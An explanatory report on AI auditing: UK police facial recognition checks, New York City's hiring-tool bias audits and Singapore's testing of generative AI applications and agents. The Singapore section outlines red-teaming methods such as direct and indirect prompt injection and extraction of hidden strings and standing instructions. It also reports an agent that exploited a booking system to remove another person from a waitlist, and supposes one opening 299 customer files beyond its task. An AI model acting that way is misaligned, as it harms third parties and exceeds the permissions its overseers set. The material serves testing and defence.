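None of these tests measured what police officers do with a match. Inspectors who examined searches of stored images found gaps in the human checks that the Home Office had said protected people from the software's bias. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the result. Some users had searched with images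 that were blurred or showed several faces.

The inspectors also found custody images that police should have deleted. Keeping these images breaches privacy and exposes the people in them to a possible false match in every search. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. In a separate case involving live cameras in London, Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

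The choice of people for a watchlist also affects the error rates. Essex's criteria range from people wanted by the courts to missing people and those at risk of harm, and the force does not routinely record the list's ethnic make-up. Since most false matches occur between people of similar origin, age and sex, a list of mostly young Black men would cause more false alerts for young Black men in the crowd. NPL's list had equal numbers from each group, so its results do not include this effect.

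Even if a system is accurate, it may not be lawful for the police to scan a crowd with it. According to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray reviewed the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2019 and found their legal basis unclear. They doubted that it would satisfy human rights law. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 forces had used live face recognition by March 2026. In November 2026 the government announced specific laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

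## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

BSI let Corsight announce a completed test without publishing any results by group. By contrast, under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and post the figures for each sex and ethnic group on its website. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

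### What employers have to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses statistics, machine learning or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

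The law can therefore cover a piece of software at one company but not at another. Suppose two employers rank applicants with the same program. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one.

An auditor counts as independent if they have never helped to use, develop or distribute the tool and, during the audit, do not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible.

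The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice lists the characteristics the tool assesses and explains how to request another selection process, though the employer need not offer one. The fine is up to \$500 for a first violation and \$500 to \$1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

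### The calculation

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If an employer selects 40 of 200 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{40/200}{30/100}=\frac{0.20}{0.30}\approx 0.67$$

The rules do not require a margin of error. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.00, so chance could almost explain the gap.

Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants and compares those shares in the same way. This works poorly if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

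Auditors also have to compare combinations of sex and ethnicity, which can reveal gaps that don't appear when each is measured separately. In the city's own example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women. The second ratio is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

Because small groups give unstable results, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women. The employer selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The exclusion is reasonable for a single audit, but if auditors apply it every year, nobody examines how the tool treats these women. The summary must still include the group's size and selection rate,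 so a reader could combine several years of figures.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers and regulators know the 0.8 warning threshold as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. In the culture-fit example, White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian applicants 0.65, yet an employer that published those figures would comply with the law and could keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department leaves employers to work out what those laws require.

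An impact ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a tool is unbiased. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many applicants.

### Pooled, invented and missing data

An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, which may hire too few people for a meaningful audit. It can also hide discrimination completely:

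| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose one employer selects half of all applicants and another selects a tenth, and both treat men and women equally. If 300 men and 100 women apply to the first, and 100 men and 300 women to the second, the pooled rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.5. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Publishing each employer's figures next to the pooled ones would solve both problems.

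Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. The researchers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained so many identical figures that they probably relied on the same analyses.

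An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, and the city sets no standard for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will produce similar scores for every group regardless of what the real tool does.

Missing answers are a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. If an employer selected $s$ of the $n$ people known to belong to a group, and $x$ other applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

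$$\frac{s}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose 50 applicants of unknown sex are added to the 200 women in the first example. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 16% to 36%, and its ratio to the men's 30% anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they spread those applicants in proportion to the known groups.

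The city forbids employers to fill these gaps by guessing. This is probably sensible, given how often guesses from names and addresses were wrong in North Carolina, but some auditors guess anyway. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the national population.

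### How many employers publish

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent by email.

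The 95% of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, might have decided that their use falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful or a violation. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

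Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier study. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and the ratios are independent, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one below 0.8.

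Unpublished audits raise a more serious doubt. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some thought that many or even most tools on the market would have ratios below four-fifths. One employer removed a report with low ratios from its website. Employers have a clear incentive to withhold low ratios, because fines for one continuing violation come to at most \$547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

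Auditors also depend on others for their data. The law places no duty on vendors, and some auditors had to press them hard for records or work around confidentiality agreements. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, although the rules bar their employees from serving as auditors.

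### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

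The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. Both checks covered only companies that had published something, so they provide little evidence about employers that published nothing.

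The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a firm that conducts bias audits, reports that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of looking for violations without a complaint. This leaves the largest gap open, because an applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

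New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026), which also became law in January 2026, orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the audit requirement. Since January 2026 Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from October 2027 Connecticut will require detailed notices but no audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's courts may take an employer's own bias testing into account, so companies there could still have a reason to test.

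### Public figures and untested properties

The law's main achievement is getting employers to publish numbers they would otherwise keep private. This let Gerchick and colleagues recalculate the ratios, compare years and show how much the results depended on missing answers. They found that 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Nearly all the audits name the auditor, although the rules don't require it, so a careless auditing firm risks its reputation.

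The ratios only compare selection rates between groups. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample, yet it would be useless for finding people who can do the job. A low ratio may have a lawful explanation if the tool tests a skill that the work needs. The auditor doesn't have to examine whether the tool identifies capable applicants or whether a low ratio has such an explanation. Equal selection rates are also only one of the fairness criteria that conflicted in Amsterdam.

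New York's law does not require audits to compare applicants by age or disability. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, settled a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants, a comparison the New York audits leave out. The law also does not require anyone to check whether applicants can raise their scores by copying phrases from the job advertisement, or whether the model leaks personal data. Employers must disclose what data the tool collects and how long they keep it, but no auditor has to verify the disclosure.

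*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave open how the auditor gains access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor may go further than the minimum, but a client that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for more.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public archive. This would stop companies from quietly replacing or deleting old results. It would not affect employers that have decided the law doesn't cover their software, unless the city also required them to file that decision and their reasons.

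## Singapore's tests of complete generative AI applications

In Singapore, companies volunteer to have their generative AI applications tested. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, runs this work with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Testers look for many kinds of failure, whereas New York City has auditors compare only selection rates. Singapore's published reports describe the methods in detail but leave out most of the results, while New York City requires employers to publish their figures.

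### AI Verify's three tests and 85 questions

AI Verify, the older programme, combines technical tests of a conventional model with a checklist about how the company built and manages it. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), covers a mock model that predicts whether a borrower will default.

The technical half has three tests, on explainability, robustness and fairness. The model got 50% of the original test cases right and 26% of deliberately altered ones. The share of its predictions that were wrong differed between the two genders by four percentage points for one outcome and one point for the other. These small gaps mean little because the model was wrong on half of the original cases. The explainability test lists gender and race among the model's eight inputs, but the fairness test compared only genders.

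For the other half, the company answers 85 questions about its procedures. It answered "yes", which requires documentary evidence, to 32 questions, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The answers can put a test result in context. For instance, altered inputs halved this model's accuracy, and the company had no strategy for handling attacks on the live system. Privacy appears only in the checklist, because none of the three tests covers leakage.

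Neither half has a pass mark. The summary page shows that three out of three tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished running them.

### Why the 2025 pilot tested applications

In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. Each application had to be live or in preparation for launch, and the company that built or used it could not be its tester.

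The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for testing the application instead of the language model inside it. One is context, since an invented fact does more damage in a hospital than on a staff helpdesk. The other is complexity, since a company connects the model to its own documents, databases and software, and any of these can fail. A general test of the model would not reveal, for example, that a shop's chatbot is using last year's price list.

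The applications included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. The foundation's chart of risks lists 15 applications under inaccuracy, five under unfair bias and three under inappropriate disclosure of data. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding suitable test data, because nobody has a ready-made set of questions and answers about one company's documents.

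### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose the bank from the loan example adds a chatbot, and a customer asks whether she can repay her loan early without a fee. Her question passes through six stages, and a tester with enough access can measure something at each:

| Stage | What happens | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Software screens the question for attacks and sensitive data | Share of hostile messages stopped; share of harmless ones blocked |
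| Retrieval | A search finds passages about early repayment in the bank's documents | How often, and how high in the results, the right passage appears |
| Prompt | Software combines the passages, the question and the bank's standing instructions | Whether the model still follows the instructions when a user tells it to ignore them |
| Model | The language model writes an answer | Share of its claims that the passages support; share of the necessary facts it includes |
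| Output filter | Software screens the answer for harmful content and private data | Failures with the filter on and off |
| Human reviewer | An employee approves or corrects the answer | Share of deliberately planted errors the employee catches |

For the retrieval stage of an investment research assistant, the testing firm QuantPi used measures including the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

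Here $n$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the first correct passage in the search results for question $i$. If the first correct passages for three questions are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is 0.58.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that draws on the pilot, calls this component testing. Output testing checks only the application's final answers. IMDA recommends component tests to find the cause of bad answers, and also when the answers look good. For example, the search might find an irrelevant page, but the chatbot might still tell the customer correctly that there is no fee, because most banks in the training data charge none. It would then keep giving that answer after the bank introduced a fee.

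A tester can examine a component alone or compare the application with and without it. Suppose the chatbot gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 hostile prompts with the output filter off, and 10 with it on. The filter stops three-quarters of the harmful answers that reach it. Tested alone, the same filter might catch 95% of a standard collection of harmful texts, since those are probably more obvious than the harmful answers the model gives despite its training.

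Filters can also block too much. One measure at Changi Airport was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. The Sichuan standard has no such measure.

Third-party services need testing too. The AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) describes a test of a document translation service in which the system became unstable after long runs and some translations failed for no clear reason. The testers concluded that the company should monitor each third-party service separately. Testers need a record of the intermediate steps to trace a failure to one component, and in four of the pilot's cases those records were not detailed enough.

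### Right recommendations from wrong facts

Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports. Each summary contains eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and a recommended time for the patient's next examination, based on American guidelines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital was worried about wrong facts and departures from the guidelines. It wanted to use the tool widely without someone checking every summary.

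The hospital had already tried a standard automatic score for the quality of summaries. Such a score may give every statement equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. The testing firm SoftServe therefore checked the facts and the recommendation separately. An ordinary program compared the model's output with the correct answers, which medical experts had supplied for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a set of rules and applied them to the facts the model had extracted, so that it could distinguish misreading a report from misapplying the guidelines.

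The scores are confidential, but SoftServe and the hospital disclosed that the model sometimes made the right recommendation based on wrong facts. For example, a patient might have both one large polyp and several small ones, either of which is enough to bring the next examination forward. If the model misses the large polyp, its recommendation is still right. The same mistake would lead to a wrong recommendation for a patient who has only a large polyp. A tester who checked only recommendations would count the first case as a success.

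The test also showed that SoftServe's own rules did not cover some unusual cases. A sample of 100 reports is too small for what the hospital wants to do, because even if the model had made no mistakes, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. The case study mentions validating 1,000 examples, which would lower that limit to 0.3%.

### Damaged queries and confidential data

Resaro tested the robustness of an assistant that the software company Tookitaki offers to money-laundering investigators. Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries by removing values, inserting errors and introducing wrong numbers or contradictions. It then checked whether the assistant's written account still contained the right amounts, dates, names and critical instructions. A language model extracted these details from the text for comparison.

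The measures included precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of required facts that appear correctly. If an account should contain ten facts and states eight, of which six are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The tester measures robustness by how far these figures fall between the original and the damaged queries. The tester also has to decide what counts as a good answer to a damaged query. When the amount of a transfer is missing, the assistant should leave it out or point out the gap, and the worst response is to invent a plausible figure. The foundation published no scores for this test either.

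The firm Vulcan tested data disclosure by trying to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets and its own standing instructions. This risk differs from leakage of training data because an application can disclose files that its model can look up but never trained on.

In a 2026 competition, participants tried to extract hidden strings of text from simulated applications. Using hidden strings made success easy to verify. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that simple prompting techniques could be enough to extract the strings. The organisers deliberately made some of the seven challenges easy, so the results do not indicate how often real applications leak.

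### When a language model grades the answers

A simple program can't mark a paragraph the way it marks a multiple-choice test. For the translation service, the testing firm AIDX tried BLEU, which scores a translation by how many word sequences it shares with a reference version. Correct translations sometimes scored badly. IMDA's example of the problem is "The cat sleeps on the sofa" and "A feline snoozes on the couch", which mean the same but share only the words "on the".

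Testers therefore often use a second language model as a judge, as they did for 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications (the foundation's text and table give different counts). A judge is fast and cheap, but it can give the same answer different marks on different runs, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warns of bias when the two models come from the same family, though PwC had not seen it in its own tests.

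Instructions to the judge can also be ambiguous. "Faithful to the source" could mean that the source supports every statement, or only that it contradicts none. If the bank's chatbot invents a branch's opening hours and the documents don't mention them, the answer is faithful only in the second sense.

To calibrate a judge, human experts grade some of the same answers and count its mistakes. Suppose the judge marks 10% of the chatbot's answers as wrong. The experts find that it catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The true error rate is then

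$$\frac{0.10-0.05}{0.80-0.05}\approx 6.7\%$$

About 67 of every 1,000 answers contain real errors. The judge catches 53 of these and wrongly flags 47 correct answers. If an update halved the true error rate, the share of answers the judge flags would fall only from 10% to 7.5%, so the bank would underestimate the improvement.

The experts need a large enough sample to measure how often the judge detects wrong answers. If they grade 200 random answers, they can expect to find only about 13 wrong ones. If the judge flagged ten of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. How the experts' sample is chosen also matters. In the translation project, AIDX sent experts selected cases, such as low-scoring results and responses in high-risk categories. Checking low scores shows where an automatic grader was too harsh, but experts must also read a random sample of high-scoring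 answers to find bad ones it scored too generously.

The risk is greater when the judge guides an attack. At Changi Airport, the firm PRISM Eval used a program that repeatedly rewrote its hostile prompts according to a judge's scores. Such a search can also find harmless answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful, so a person needs to confirm the apparent successes.

### The Starter Kit's four risks, and then a fifth

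IMDA released a draft of the Starter Kit for consultation in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the Starter Kit's four original risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The final version, released in January 2026, explains how to test for each.

A hallucination is an answer that is false or that the source documents do not support. Testers ask questions within the application's subject, to check that it answers accurately, and outside it, to check that it declines when it should. A bank's chatbot, for example, should decline to give medical advice. To test for undesirable content, they record what kinds of harmful text the application produces, how easily they can elicit it and whether it refuses too often.

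What counts as harmful depends partly on the country. AIDX needed examples from the company Fourtitude to test a customer service chatbot for Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) adds that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without another system's rate to compare it with.

Data disclosure covers any sensitive material the application can access, including customer records and its own instructions. Adversarial attacks can be direct, as when a user types a message designed to override the safeguards, or indirect, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the application will read. A tester could plant such a document among the files the loan chatbot searches.

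The draft had no separate category for unfair decisions, although some pilot participants tested for them. The firm Fairly calculated impact ratios by sex, race and their combinations for MIND Interview's candidate screening tool, much as New York's auditors do. The 2026 version adds "bias in decision making" as a fifth risk, with two kinds of test. Parity testing compares outcomes between groups. Perturbation testing changes one characteristic, such as the sex stated on a CV, and checks whether the recommendation changes. Perturbation testing gives clearer evidence of direct discrimination but misses discrimination through stand-ins such as postcode, because the tester leaves those unchanged.

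Fairness can also depend on the language a customer uses. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) mentions a test of a Thai technology group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters.

### Pass marks and sample sizes

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own pass marks and advises setting them before testing. For illegal content and other severe harm, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. In other cases, a company can compare the application with human performance, a competitor or the application's previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of answers to be safe. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe answers to the full set and still pass, although even one failure in a high-stakes category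 calls for investigation.

Companies may also relax a threshold after seeing the results if they can justify it, for instance because they have added another safeguard. Outsiders could not tell a justified change from one made just to pass the test unless the company published both thresholds and its reasons.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. That is enough to find common faults, but 50 prompts without a failure only put the failure rate below about 6%. For rare faults, it repeats an estimate by Guardrails AI, another of the pilot's testers, that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The number is far too low. The correct calculation is

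$$n=\frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln(1-0.0001)}\approx 92{,}000$$

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%.

### The kit for AI agents

An agent carries out tasks with software tools, so a tester has to examine its actions as well as its final answer. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had got a place could have counted this as a success.

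On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) gives its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the results and the logs.
4. Keep monitoring the agent and test it again.

The tester checks which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. These checks can reveal privacy problems that don't appear in the output. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent for one customer's balance, and the agent opens 300 customers' files before giving the right figure. Only the log would show that the agent opened the other 299 files, so the log must be complete and the agent must not be able to alter it.

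More than 20 companies that use or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the guide, as did Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

### Accredited testing firms

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise competent testers. The government announced an accreditation scheme on 18 May 2026, according to the Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The first five accredited firms, named on 14 October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

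The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the requirements for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks a firm's technical competence in the tests it offers, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and requires the firm to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only a documented scope, so a firm accredited to test chatbots for harmful content is not automatically accredited to test agents.

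The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system the firm tests. It lists things an assessment does not cover, including later updates, differences in deployment and the risks of integration with third-party systems. This last exclusion is awkward because integration was one of the pilot's main reasons for testing whole applications. A bank hiring an accredited firm would need to ask for integration tests specifically.

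All five are also listed among the pilot's testers. That experience is relevant, but the foundation has close ties to the firms it assesses. It matched some of them with clients in the pilot and may introduce accredited firms to customers. If the foundation published how many firms applied and how many it rejected, readers could better judge how strict the scheme is.

### Volunteers, reviewers and unpublished scores

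The pilot relied on volunteers, as CAICT's evaluations do, and IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results. Outsiders therefore cannot know how many of the 17 applications did badly. Under a similar rule in the successor programme, participants publish limited details but not their results, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview*.

Secrecy probably persuaded more companies to take part, and some testers worried about revealing their methods of attack. But readers of the Singapore case studies can learn only how to run a similar test, whereas researchers could use New York's published ratios to recalculate the figures and find errors. The pilot also did not measure whether two firms testing the same application would reach the same verdict. Two applications had more than one tester, but the firms did different jobs.

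In 12 of the 17 cases, a person was involved before the output took effect. If an application gets 4% of its outputs wrong and an employee catches three-quarters of those errors, 1% of outputs contain an error that gets through. Removing the employee would raise that to 4% without any change to the software. IMDA warns that reviewers become less reliable when they have too much output to check, so a company that relies on them needs to test them at their real workload.

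A test result also no longer applies once the supplier changes the model, or the company edits its documents, instructions or filters. Testers need the earlier answers to compare the old and new versions fully, but AIDX deleted its test data and results at the end of the translation project. A later tester would probably have only the summary figures in the evaluation report. At the hospital, SoftServe can rerun its program on the old reports with little effort, but busy doctors have to write the correct answers before it can test new kinds of report.

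## Two trials of stage-by-stage assessment

Most of the Singapore testers began with a finished or nearly finished application, when it was too late to ask whether anyone needed it. Two research teams tried assessments that start earlier. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for outside assessors that a team at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States designed and tried on two systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how a team in Austria assessed its own facial-emotion recogniser against a German catalogue and fixed faults as it found them.

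### Interviews and documents at five stages

In the Carnegie Mellon procedure, the assessor interviews people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and people it affects. The assessor also requests the data, source code, models and documentation. The procedure covers 41 topics in five stages. Each topic gets two grades from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading), one for how the team worked, based on the interviews, and one for what the work produced, based on the requested material.

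| Stage | A question from the interviews | What the top grade for outcomes requires |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition and problem formulation | Which alternatives without AI did you consider? | Strong reason to believe the system beats current practice and those alternatives |
| Data collection and processing | How do you measure the quality of the data? | Properly collected data that represent the people concerned |
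| Statistical modelling | How does the model perform across different groups? | A comparison of many models on all relevant measures |
| Testing and validation | Who benefits and who is harmed in real use? | A real-world test with a large enough sample |
| Deployment and monitoring | What would make you shut the system down? | Automatic alerts and a tested way to return to an earlier version |

None of the 41 topics is devoted to deliberate attacks on the model. Fairness and privacy appear mainly as goals that the team sets early on and the assessor later compares with the model's results.

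### A separate rating for missing evidence

The assessor combines the 82 grades into one of four ratings for each stage and for the whole system:

1. "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation."
2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. The system meets best practice.

A stage gets a 1 if the assessor lacks the access to grade even one item. Otherwise it gets a 2 if any grade is lagging, a 3 if the lowest grade is basic, and a 4 if every grade is intermediate or better. The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. Unlike in the Sichuan standard's weighted score, a good result can't make up for a bad one.

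If the supplier of the loan model refuses to show where its training records came from, the assessor can give that item an access rating of 1, so the bank knows that nobody has checked it. Without a rating for access, the assessor could leave the item out, which would reward the refusal, or mark it as a failure, which would accuse the supplier without evidence.

Putting missing access at the bottom of the same scale as quality is less sensible. Because a 1 overrides a 2, a supplier with a serious known fault could withhold one document and be rated "inadequate access" overall, instead of failing to meet baseline expectations. The report also lists the individual grades, so a careful reader could still find the fault, but a separate line for access would be clearer.

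The rule is also very strict. If an assessor has a 99% chance of getting enough evidence for each grade, and the chances are independent, the probability of being able to give all 82 is only

$$0.99^{82}\approx 0.44$$

### A document tagger and a housing tool

Kim and colleagues first tried the procedure on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm. The firm had abandoned the tool by the time they interviewed four employees. The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. For this trial, they interviewed seven people, including three users, but nobody who needed housing.

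Neither pilot collected data, model results or documentation, so both tested only the interview half of the procedure. Strictly applied, the procedure's rules would have given both systems a 1. The paper does not report an overall rating for either system.

The interviews did find problems. A leader on the tagging project said the business had wanted to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users properly at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

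Some interviewees had trouble with the procedure itself. Several had held more than one role, and developers said real projects go back and forth between stages. The housing tool had passed through three successive teams, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before. That user, who had no technical background, doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.

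Kim and colleagues also presented the procedure to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who commented without using it. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Experts also suggested changes for companies that buy a model, because these companies may have no modelling stage of their own to assess. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. These comments are useful for improving the design but weak evidence that the procedure works. The accounting firm PwC, which sells AI testing, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

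### An emotion recogniser and the Fraunhofer catalogue

The catalogue that Autischer and colleagues used comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides it into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, data protection, transparency, protection against accidents and attacks, and the balance of control between people and the system. The assessor first judges how much damage a failure in each dimension could do, and skips any dimension where it would be low. For the rest, the assessor analyses the risks, sets criteria and gathers evidence that the team has met them, from the data through to operation. The evidence can be a document, a test report or a description of a process. The catalogue sets no universal pass marks, because a figure that suits one application may be too strict or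 too lenient for another.

The emotion recogniser belongs to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story changes with the emotion on the viewer's face. The model classifies this emotion as anger, fear, calm or surprise. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so Autischer and colleagues built a close copy as a starting point. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked the time to examine other dimensions that also carried a medium risk. So the assessment did not cover data protection, although the system films people's faces.

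The original model came with no information on the race, sex or age of the people in its images, so nobody could compare groups. The team used software to estimate these characteristics and found too many white faces and too few very young and very old ones.

The other main fault emerged when they ran the model. Its documented accuracy of about 54% had looked acceptable, but it typically gave its chosen emotion a probability of only 27%, when an even split between four emotions would be 25%. They also measured the entropy of its answers,

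$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i$$
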